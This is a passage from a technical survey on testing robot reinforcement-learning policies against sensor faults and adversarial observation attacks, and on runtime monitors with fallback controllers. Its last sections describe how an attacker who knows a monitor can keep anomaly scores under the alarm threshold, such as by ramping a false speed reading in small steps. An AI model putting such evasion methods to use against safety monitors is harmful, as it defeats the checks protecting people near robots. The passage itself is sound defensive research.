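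The researchers added the perturbations to the features the policy received, not to the scene in front of the camera. This represents an attacker who has taken over the software between the camera and the policy, since there may be no real image that produces the perturbed features. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) tested an attack through the camera, using cubes and cylinders with textures optimised in simulation. The objects also misled the policy on a real robot, although lighting, shadows and print quality weakened the effect slightly.

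The trial used one robot and one policy, in four sessions over two days. The researchers did not alternate between conditions, so a low battery or a change in daylight could have affected one condition more than another. As a check, they ended every session with an attack-free run, and the robot never left the track in these runs. The guided attack also had a higher mean cost than the weaker attack in all four within-session comparisons.

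### Random noise on the robot and in simulation

Random noise with a radius of 0.1 did no measurable harm to the robot. In simulation, noise with the same nominal radius raised the mean cost of four undefended policies to between 12 and 129. This difference has several possible explanations, and no experiment has separated them.

The perturbation radius may amount to a much smaller error on the robot than in simulation. In the simulated tasks it applies to physical quantities such as speed, but on the robot it applies almost entirely to encoder features, and the paper doesn't report how much these normally vary. If a typical feature varies by 1 or more during a drive, an error of 0.1 is small.

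Noise also cancels out more when there are more inputs, as in the earlier example with camera pixels. For a linear policy with $n$ inputs and weights of equal size, an attack at the full radius shifts the steering command $\sqrt{3n}$ times as far as uniform noise typically does. This ratio is about 20 for the robot's 130 inputs and 4.6 for the seven numbers in the simulated car's body state. The higher ratio could explain the large gap between attack and noise on the robot, although real policies aren't linear.

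The policies also learned from different inputs: the robot's from real camera images, which contain some noise, and the simulated ones from exact states. Liu and colleagues found that training on random noise protects well against similar noise. A wide speed margin is a less likely explanation, because the robot already used 4.2 of the 5 percentage points in its speeding budget. It may still have had plenty of room before the edge of the track.

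Finally, the samples are small. At 95% confidence, the true exit rate could be as high as 45% after no exits in five segments, and as high as 28% after none in nine.

A tester could check whether the units are responsible by recording the features while the robot stands still and while it drives, then scaling the noise for each feature to its measured variation. Even this would not reproduce ordinary camera errors, because dim light or a dirty lens can shift many features together for minutes, whereas the noise in the trial was independent for each feature. The result therefore doesn't show that the robot would be safe with a dirty lens.

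Other learned controllers have also tolerated heavy random noise. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018), simulated navigation policies withstood laser range errors with a standard deviation of 1 m, more than three times the robot's radius. A policy also drove a real Fetch robot about 240 m over three runs without a collision, though with no artificial noise. These results are encouraging only for independent noise.

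### Faults that a noise test leaves out

As described earlier, some sensor faults exceed any radius based on normal noise, and independent noise almost never imitates a constant offset or a slow drift. A constant offset, also called a bias, can have severe effects. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, added 0.3 rad/s to the yaw-rate reading of a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot failed to walk as commanded in all 16 episodes. A bias in a rate also causes a growing error in anything the software calculates by adding up that rate over time. After five seconds, a heading calculated from this reading would be wrong by 1.5 rad, or 86 degrees.

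Counting only falls can understate the effect of such faults. Ziegler and colleagues ran 640 episodes with 20 kinds of fault and included a push in half of the episodes. The robot stayed up for the full 20 seconds in 373 episodes, but kept close to the commanded velocity in only 259 of these. In the other 114, it moved at the wrong speed or in the wrong direction, which could take it into a person or over a kerb. The faults did not cause every failure, since the robot walked correctly in only 35 of 64 episodes with noise and pushes but no fault.

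Delay causes a position error that depends on how the robot moves. At 0.36 m/s, an image that is half a second old misplaces an obstacle by 18 cm, but if the robot and obstacle are both stationary, the delay causes no error. A test with a fixed position error would be too harsh when the robot is slow and too lenient when it is fast.

A sensor that stops working can deliver nothing or repeat its last reading. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared these failures in robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, freezing the wrist camera's image hardly changed the commands during the first 20 steps, so a test that ended there would have missed the failure. Between steps 50 and 79, the commands pointed in directions almost unrelated to the normal ones. One model's task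 success rate was low under both failures, at 21% with a black wrist image and 0% with a frozen one, but sustained high contact forces occurred in 36% of episodes with the frozen image and in none with the black one.

Suh and colleagues also tested a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. When the image from the camera overlooking the scene was black, the arm succeeded nine times but touched something it shouldn't have in two of those nine. With normal images, it succeeded every time without such contact. The policy had no cost budget, but these results show why a tester should record unsafe contact even when the robot completes its task.

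Errors can also be largest when the robot is already at risk. On four-legged robots, software estimates the body's tilt from motion sensors and a model of the legs. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared this estimate with motion-capture measurements and found errors of almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor. They note that the errors grow on uneven or slippery ground and when something pushes the robot. A test that draws errors independently of the robot's situation would leave out this link and could make the robot look safer than it is.

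Few studies have focused on sensor dropout, according to *MEMBOT* (2025). In *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021), researchers simulated the loss of a position marker on a real robot. The policy that relied on sensor feedback drifted off course and did not recover, but the researchers did not measure a safety cost.

### What other hardware trials measured

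Shi and colleagues attacked a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, that had already been used in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to make the robot fall. The attacker could change the estimated roll, pitch and yaw by up to 3 degrees and send hostile movement commands of up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s. Each input could change by at most a tenth of its maximum in 0.02 seconds, so an error took at least 0.2 seconds to reach 3 degrees.

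The attack toppled the robot both in simulation and in reality. The attack failed in both when orientation errors were limited to 2 degrees. That threshold is close to the robot's normal estimation error, but in simulation neither orientation errors nor hostile commands alone could make the robot fall. A tester who adds sensor errors only while the robot walks straight ahead may miss combinations of error and turning that topple it.

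An attacker trained only to lower the robot's reward did not make it fall. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a reward-minimising attack can leave a policy safe. Random pushes also failed to expose the weakness of a simpler controller in simulation. Four kinds of random push caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while a learned attacker with the same force limit caused a fall every time. Three of 100 volunteers with a robotics background toppled the simulated robot with a joystick in the five minutes each was given.

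Shi and colleagues then continued the ANYmal controller's training, with a 5% chance of meeting the learned attacker instead of random disturbances. New attackers failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s. The controller had no cost budget, so these results don't show how the same training would affect a constrained policy. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies similar training to a humanoid robot that uses a laser-based map of the ground.

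Most studies that measure a cost on hardware have not perturbed the robot's observations. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained constrained policies in simulation and ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot. Policies trained with varied physics, such as different friction, stayed within their cost budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots. The SPiDR method adds a penalty to the cost wherever simulators with different physics predict different next states, and its policies stayed within the budget. *CaT* (2024) measured how often a constrained four-legged robot exceeded its torque limit on real stairs, slopes and platforms.

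| Trial | Robot | Trained with cost constraints | Observation errors introduced | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* | Wheeled robot | Yes | Optimised and random, in the encoded features | Speeding, fast turns and exits |
| As and colleagues | Race car and four-legged robot | Yes | None | Cost against a budget |
| *CaT* | Four-legged robot | Yes | None | Time above the torque limit |
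| Shi and colleagues | Four-legged robot | No | Orientation errors with hostile commands | Falls |
| Suh and colleagues | Arm | No | Black or frozen camera image | Contacts, drops and joint limits |

None of these trials measured a constrained policy's cost under bias, drift, dropout or delay on a real robot. The SPiDR results show that such a trial needs fault-free runs on the same hardware, because without them a tester could blame the sensor fault for violations that come from the difference between the simulator and the robot.

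### A staged procedure

The stage that takes the fewest resources is replaying recorded sensor errors in simulation. As with the perturbation radius, the tester measures these errors by recording the robot's sensors alongside a more accurate instrument, such as motion capture. The simulator then adds unbroken stretches of the errors to its true readings, because shuffling them would destroy their correlation over time. Errors recorded while the robot was slipping should go into simulated episodes in which it slips. The tester should simulate a delay by delivering readings late, so that its effect depends on the simulated motion.

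Detecting sensor bias requires an independent instrument. *NeuronsGym* (2023) estimated the noise of a laser range sensor by taking 50 readings at each of five places and treating the average at each place as the true distance. This method works for random noise, but it cannot detect a constant offset, because the offset is part of the average.

The recordings may not contain rare faults, so the tester has to add them separately and vary when they start. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) offers a useful example from simulated navigation. It starts a complete loss of vision 0, 2, 4 or 6 seconds into an episode, and in another test switches both cameras off for part of every four-second cycle. The tester should also log the fault that actually occurred. *Alpha* (2026) requested image delays of 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds, but the stored history was too short, so all three settings produced the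 same delay. Without a log, the robot would have seemed equally robust to all three.

Optimised attacks also belong at this stage. They vary the movement commands as well as the errors, within limits on size and rate of change taken from the recordings. A policy that exceeds its cost budget at this stage isn't ready to run on hardware.

In the next stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing, the policy runs on the robot's own computer with its real drivers, filters and network, while a simulator supplies the sensor data and the wheels or legs are kept off the ground. The tester should inject each fault where it would arise on the robot. For example, a spike in the range sensor's readings should enter before any filter, because the filter may remove it or spread it over several readings. This stage can reveal delays and lost messages that the simulator left out. The tester should also check at this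 stage that the physical stop cuts motor power without relying on the computer that runs the policy.

If an older policy already drives the robot safely, its recordings can be used as another check on a new policy before it drives. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) weight each recorded cost by how much more or less likely the new policy is than the old one to take the recorded actions up to that point, then calculate an upper confidence bound on the new policy's expected cost. They tested the method with badly calibrated simulators, not sensor faults. For policies without memory, the weighting should also work when the recorded observations contain errors, as long as the recorded costs are correct. But it can't account for a fault that never occurred in the recordings. The method is also practical only when the two policies are very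 similar, because the weights multiply over time. If the new policy is 5% more likely to take each recorded action over 300 steps, the final weight is about 2.3 million.

In the final stage, the robot drives slowly in a clear area while a person stands ready at the physical stop. The tester starts with small errors and increases either the error or the speed, but not both at once. Passing at low speed doesn't show that the robot will pass at full speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Limiting the throttle also changes how the robot responds to the policy, so the fault-free runs need the same limit.

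Each session should include fault-free runs, runs with random noise and runs with the fault under test, in random order, and end with another fault-free run. Anyone who judges whether the robot left the track should not know which condition is running. An independent instrument should measure the speed and position used to calculate the cost, since the robot's own sensors are under test. The tester should define in advance when to press the stop button, and report stopped runs separately from completed runs and from runs in which the robot left the track.

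The number of runs depends on the failure rate the tester needs to rule out. As with trained policies, 59 independent runs without a failure rule out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence, and about 300 rule out a rate above 1%. Tests of this size are possible on real robots. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) tested three separately trained policies per method on an ANYmal-D, with 100 crossings of a 25 cm step for each policy. The researchers restarted the robot's software whenever they switched policies.

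## Detecting bad observations and switching to a fallback controller

Tests before release can't cover every sensor fault a robot will encounter, and a policy trained to withstand small errors can still fail on large ones. A runtime monitor adds protection during operation. It scores how suspicious each observation is, and when the score passes a threshold, the robot switches from the policy to a fallback controller, which is usually simpler and more cautious. The design also needs a rule for when the policy may resume control.

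The monitor has to check the observations themselves. Monitoring the reward is not enough, because it can stay normal or rise under a maximum-reward attack. Estimating the cost from the robot's own sensors has a similar weakness, because a car whose speed reading is too low will undercount its speeding violations.

### What a monitor can measure

The simplest monitors measure how far an observation lies from those in clean episodes. One common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

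$$z_t = (x_t - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x_t - \mu),$$

where $x_t$ is the observation and $\mu$ is the mean of the clean observations. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Another option is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an observation and then reconstructs it. Its reconstruction error tends to be larger for inputs unlike those in training.

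Both scores can detect a range sensor that suddenly reads zero in open space, but they miss false observations that look ordinary. If a car drives at 1.45 and the sensor reports 1.40, the scores barely change because both speeds are common in clean episodes. They also miss a delayed reading, because it was correct a moment earlier.

Ensemble disagreement uses several networks that learn the same prediction from different random samples of the clean data. Their predictions tend to be similar on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones, so the variance can serve as an anomaly score. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared three ways to measure uncertainty and found that ensembles detected unfamiliar conditions best. But the variance can also be low for a false reading that resembles the training data.

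The prediction gap is a score equal to the difference between the received observation and the one a learned model predicts from the previous observation and action. It detects jumps even when the values before and after are both ordinary. A robot that drives at 1.5 m/s and takes 20 readings a second moves 7.5 cm between readings, so its distance from a wall can't fall from 3 m to 2 m in one step.

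A constant offset, however, produces a gap only when it begins. Suppose the robot is 2.00 m from the wall when its sensor starts to read 25 cm too long. The reading is 2.25 m, 25 cm more than predicted. At the next step, the model starts from 2.25 m and predicts 2.175 m. The robot is really at 1.925 m, so the sensor also reads 2.175 m and the gap is zero. An offset that grows by 1 cm per step never produces a gap above 1 cm, although it reaches 25 cm in 1.25 seconds.

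An independent sensor can detect such errors. A working second range sensor's readings will differ from the faulty one's for as long as the offset lasts. Similarly, a compass could reveal the yaw-rate bias of 0.3 rad/s that stopped a simulated four-legged robot from walking as commanded. If the compass were accurate to 0.1 rad, the heading calculated from the yaw rate would drift outside that tolerance after a third of a second.

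### Detection results from 2017 to 2026

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used a model that predicts the current screen from earlier screens and actions to protect agents that play Atari games. A monitor compares the policy's action probabilities for the predicted and received screens. If they differ too much, the agent acts on the predicted screen. In five games, with attacks on half of all steps, the method compared well with three detectors that use a single image. The researchers counted only perturbations that changed the agent's action. This criterion suits games with a few distinct actions better than driving, where a slight change in throttle at every step can take a car over the speed limit.

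In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) protected simulated robots without changing their policies. Their monitor is an autoencoder with a memory of earlier observations. It raises an alarm when any coordinate of its reconstruction differs from the observation by more than a threshold. A second network, the denoiser, then replaces the observation with an estimate of the true one. The researchers trained the denoiser by applying attacks to recordings, so no robot had to run under attack.

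The defence kept 91% to 100% of the clean reward. Under the strongest attack, one two-legged walker earned 187 without the defence and 4,772 with it, about the same as its clean reward. One of the policies for a four-legged ant did much worse. The defence raised its reward under one attack from −157 to 1,042, compared with 5,538 without an attack.

Xiong and colleagues' monitor flagged up to 5% of clean observations. These false alarms do little harm if a denoiser replaces the flagged observations with similar values. But at 20 steps a second, a 5% rate averages one false alarm per second, so the same threshold couldn't be used to trigger an emergency stop.

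Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, tested errors that are linked over time, such as those from a smudge on a lens. They added noise to the observations from the start of each episode, then at a random moment changed how the noise at one step depended on earlier noise, without changing its size. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

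A one-step prediction gap had an average AUROC of only 0.59 over 18 such settings. DEXTER, a monitor proposed in the same study, calculates statistics such as autocorrelation over the last ten observations and scores how unusual they are. It was the best monitor in 17 of the 18 settings. In a task where a cart balances a pole, DEXTER took 13 to 23 steps on average to raise an alarm, compared with 79 to 199 for the prediction gap. It was much less reliable on a simulated robot arm. In one setting, it averaged 197 steps out of a maximum of about 200, so it rarely detected the change.

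The prediction gap took 1 to 3 steps to detect sudden, severe changes in how the cart responded to actions, while DEXTER took at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two.

More recently, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight monitors on a simulated lunar lander. Each fault began a third of the way through a 500-step recording, leaving 334 steps to detect it. The table gives the monitor with the highest AUROC for each observation fault. The last column is the share of clean steps that this monitor flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the faulty ones.

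| Fault | Best monitor | AUROC | Mean steps to alarm | Clean steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Statistics over a window | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Values randomly set to zero | Statistics over a window | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Values shuffled over time | Statistics over a window | 0.999 | 0 | 0% |
| Shifted mean and larger spread | Density of the training data | 0.997 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Delay of up to 10 steps | Prediction gap | 0.697 | 323 | 85% |

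Four of the faults were easy to detect, but delay was not. The prediction gap usually raised no alarm before the episode ended. The windowed statistics raised one after 73 steps on average, but their AUROC for delay was 0.533, so many of those alarms were probably unrelated to the fault.

These results come from one policy and 20 episodes per fault, with no attacker. Mittag and colleagues added the observation faults to recordings of completed episodes, so the policy never reacted to them. In operation, a lander with a delayed altitude reading might crash before the alarm went off, or it might fly so oddly that the fault became easier to detect.

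The comparison also shows that AUROC can overstate how well a monitor detects faults, because some scores rise towards the end of an episode even without a fault. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of clean flights as faulty, one monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.81. They therefore compared faulty steps with clean steps from the same point in the episode, which reduced that monitor's average AUROC on real faults from 0.90 to 0.54.

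### Setting the threshold

A false-alarm rate that looks low per step can still be too high in practice. At 20 steps a second, a rate of 0.1% per step gives a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Requiring three alarms in a row before switching makes mistaken switches much rarer if false alarms are independent. At a rate of 1% per step, the chance that three given steps all raise false alarms is one in a million, so the robot would switch by mistake about once in 14 hours.

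But false alarms aren't independent, because a reflection or an unusual manoeuvre usually lasts several steps. If the overall rate is still 1%, but the chance of another false alarm at the step after one is 50%, the robot switches by mistake about every 40 seconds. Requiring three alarms also delays the response to a real fault by at least two steps.

A cumulative sum is better at detecting small errors that persist. Nasvytis and colleagues update it at each step by

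$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar{A}),$$

where $A_t$ is the monitor's score and $\bar{A}$ is its average in clean episodes. If the score is 0.1 above average at every step, the sum passes a threshold of 1 on the eleventh step, even though no single score stands out.

They record the highest sum in each of a set of clean episodes and set the threshold from these peaks, aiming for a false alarm in 1% of episodes. However, the printed procedure lets the sum fall below zero during calibration but resets negative sums to zero during operation. If the sum falls to −3 in a quiet stretch and then rises by 4, calibration records a peak of 1, but the same scores produce a peak of 4 in operation. The threshold can therefore be too low, and the false-alarm rate can exceed 1%. Applying the reset during calibration as well would remove this mismatch.

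Conformal calibration uses clean episodes to guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate. The developer runs $n$ clean episodes not used to train the monitor and records the highest score in each. If a new clean episode is exchangeable with these, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ episodes. Setting the threshold at the largest recorded score therefore limits the chance of a false alarm in the new episode to at most $1/(n+1)$. A 1% limit requires 99 clean episodes, while 30 episodes can guarantee only about 3%.

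Episodes are exchangeable if their order does not affect their joint probability. This holds for independent episodes under the same conditions. It fails if the new episode takes place on a different floor, with worn tyres or after the developer has retrained the policy. Steps within an episode are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before, so the calibration has to treat a whole episode as one data point.

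The guarantee covers only false alarms, and a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, use conformal calibration to limit missed faults instead. They first define a fault as an estimation error above a stated limit. From each calibration episode with a fault, they take the monitor's score at the first step where the error exceeds this limit. They then set the threshold low enough that nearly all of these scores would raise an alarm. With $m$ such episodes and a tolerance $\delta$,

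$$\text{chance of missing a fault} \le \delta + \frac{1}{m+1} + D_{TV},$$

where $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the faults in calibration and those in operation. If the two kinds of fault have the same distribution, this term is zero, and limiting the chance of a miss to 5% takes at least 20 calibration episodes with a fault.

An attacker can choose errors that produce low scores. The faults in operation then differ from those in calibration, and $D_{TV}$ can approach 1, which makes this bound useless.

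### The distance covered before the alarm

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 0.45 m during a 0.3 s detection delay. Braking at 3 m/s² takes another 0.375 m, so the robot stops 0.825 m from where the fault began, even if the brakes respond instantly. False observations can also make the policy accelerate before the alarm. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² throughout the delay, the robot reaches 2.4 m/s and stops 1.55 m from where the fault began.

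The measured delays are often longer. At 20 steps a second, DEXTER's delay of 13 to 23 steps on the cart would last 0.65 to 1.15 s, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel about 1.0 to 1.7 m before it started braking. In a corridor 2 m wide, an alarm this late may be useless if the robot is driving towards a wall.

The robot therefore has to drive so that it can still recover if the alarm comes late. Either the monitor must be faster, or the policy must keep the robot slower and farther from hazards.

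### Simplex, shields and shared sensors

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines a capable but unproven controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A decision module checks the machine's state at regular intervals and leaves the capable controller in charge only while the simple one could still take over safely at the next check. In reinforcement learning, the policy would be the capable controller.

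A shield instead checks individual actions, using a model of the machine and a safety rule to test whether the policy's proposed action could lead to a violation. If it could, the shield substitutes a safe action. Otherwise, the policy can stay in control.

Both designs need to know the state, so a false observation can make them fail along with the policy. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1.5 m/s. Its brakes take 0.2 s to respond, and it needs 0.675 m to stop, including the distance it covers during that delay. The shield starts braking when the sensor reads 0.675 m. If the sensor reads 0.25 m too long, the wall is only 0.425 m away at that point. The shield works as designed, but the robot covers 0.30 m before the brakes respond and hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s.

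A barrier function with a margin for sensor error would prevent this crash, provided the error stays within the margin. For larger errors, the robot needs a monitor that triggers a switch to a fallback that doesn't use the faulty sensor. Wheel encoders may be enough for a fallback that stops in a straight line, for instance. A fallback that steers around obstacles using the same range sensor would have the same problem as the policy.

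### Keeping a safe fallback available

Even a fallback with its own sensor can fail if the robot switches to it at the wrong moment. A car that stops on a railway crossing isn't safe, and a walking robot that cuts power to its motors mid-stride will fall. Sinha and colleagues therefore plan the fallback before anything goes wrong.

They assume that one measurement, such as the speed from wheel encoders, always stays correct, although it isn't enough to do the task. They also define a recovery set, which contains states where a simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely using only this trusted measurement. A landed drone or a stationary aircraft can be in such a state. Their controller uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. At each step it works as follows:

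1. It makes a normal plan for the task and a fallback plan that relies only on the trusted measurement.
2. It accepts the fallback plan only if the plan avoids unsafe states and ends in the recovery set for every estimation error within the stated limit.
3. It requires both plans to start with the same action, and takes that action.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, it carries out the rest of the stored fallback plan. If not, it makes two new plans.

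The robot acts before it knows whether the next observation will be usable. Because both plans have the same first action, the robot can still continue with the fallback plan if that observation is unusable. The safety guarantee holds only if the monitor raises an alarm no later than the first error above the limit and an attacker cannot alter the trusted measurement.

In one simulation, a drone had to fly across a road where landing was unsafe. When its camera failed, it could no longer estimate its position and had to land. The controller slowed the drone before the road and crossed only once it had found a fallback plan that ended on the far side. With another controller, which looked for a fallback only after the camera had failed, the drone crash-landed on the road. The monitor in these simulations was perfect because the simulator reported every fault.

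Sinha and colleagues tested a monitor on a simulated aircraft that steered along a runway by camera. They had trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and bad weather caused large errors. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the system on 100 runs and tested it on 900 new ones. With the tolerance for missed faults set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80% of the runs where it stopped would have failed without the fallback, and the other stops were unnecessary. False alarms were rare even at a tolerance of 5%.

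The planner in this work does the task itself, without a reinforcement learning policy. Sinha and colleagues mention that it could instead change another controller's actions as little as possible, and that controller could be a constrained policy. The planner would still need a model of how the machine moves, a limit on normal estimation errors, and a recovery set that the machine can reach from wherever the policy takes it.

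### Returning control to the policy

Sinha and colleagues' controller never returns to normal operation after an alarm. This may be acceptable for an aircraft that can wait on the runway for a person, but not for a delivery robot that has a false alarm every hour.

The threshold for returning to the learned policy should be lower than the one for raising an alarm, and the score should stay below it for some time before the switch. Otherwise, a score that hovers around a single threshold would make the robot switch back and forth. The false observations also have to clear from the memory of the policy and the monitor first. If either uses the last ten observations, this takes half a second at 20 steps a second. A recurrent policy may need its hidden state reset.

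A low anomaly score isn't enough if the robot is standing still, because a frozen camera image or range reading looks correct as long as nothing in the scene moves. Before returning control to the learned policy, the robot can make a small, slow movement that is safe according to its trusted sensor and check that the other readings change as expected. This check won't reveal a constant offset in a reading.

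The policy must also be able to continue safely from the current state. A robot that has stopped at an odd angle close to a wall may be in a situation that never occurred in training. The fallback controller could first drive it to a more ordinary position. After several alarms in a short time, requiring a person to inspect the sensors is safer.

### Attackers who know the monitor

An attacker who knows how the monitor works can keep its score below the threshold. The monitor still narrows the choice of perturbations. If $h_t$ contains the earlier observations and actions, $z$ is the monitor's score and $\tau$ is the threshold, an attacker who wants to avoid an alarm can only use

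$$B_\tau(s_t) = \{\, \tilde{s} \in B(s_t) : z(\tilde{s}, h_t) \le \tau \,\}.$$

How much detection helps depends on the monitor. Suppose an attacker wants a car's speed reading to be 0.05 too low, and the monitor raises an alarm when the reading differs from its predicted value by more than 0.02. The attacker can lower the reading by 0.02, 0.04 and then 0.05 in three successive steps, and keep the offset at 0.05 without raising an alarm. At 20 steps a second, the monitor delays the full attack by a tenth of a second.

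A second speed sensor would help more. If it is accurate to 0.01 and the monitor allows the two readings to differ by 0.02, the attacker cannot shift the first sensor's reading by more than 0.03 without triggering an alarm. A car that normally holds 1.45 would reach about 1.48, still below a limit of 1.50. This protection disappears if the attacker can also alter the second sensor.

Lin and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about the monitor, and called defending against those who do an open problem. They expected that an attacker who knew about the monitor would also have to falsify earlier frames, which would give it more chances to detect the attack. Nasvytis and colleagues warned that perturbations linked over time could get past monitors that check one step at a time.

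Xiong and colleagues tested attackers who knew about both the monitor and the denoiser and tried to mislead the policy while keeping the reconstruction error low. In the worst of 40 combinations of robot, policy and attack, the reward was 28% lower than under the same attack without this knowledge, but in 23 combinations it was higher.

Those 23 results show that the informed attacks were far from optimal, because an attacker who knows the defence can still use the original attack. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to randomness in the monitor and denoiser, but an attacker can average over many random samples. The 28% loss is therefore a lower bound on the damage an informed attacker could do.

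An attacker may also want to trigger an alarm. One obviously false reading can be enough to make a robot stop, and the attacker can choose when to send it. The fallback must therefore be safe when started from any state where the robot might switch to it, and tests of the whole system should include attacks that force the switch at the worst moment. They should also search for harmful perturbations within $B_\tau(s_t)$, using a cost critic trained on episodes with the monitor running.

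None of these studies reports the episode cost of a constrained policy with and without a monitor. Lin and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues measured reward, while Nasvytis and colleagues and Mittag and colleagues measured how well monitors detect faults. The aircraft experiment comes closest because it compared safety with and without the fallback, but it used a planner rather than a constrained policy.

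A rough calculation suggests that a monitor with typical delays might not be enough. Under attack, the undefended car in Run incurred a cost of 184 over 200 steps, or 0.92 per step. If a mid-episode attack immediately caused violations at this rate, the car would accumulate a cost of about 14 before an alarm 15 steps later. That is nearly three times the budget of 5, even if the fallback caused no further violations. To stay within the budget in that episode, the car would have to stop speeding within five steps of the start of the attack, including the time it takes to slow down.
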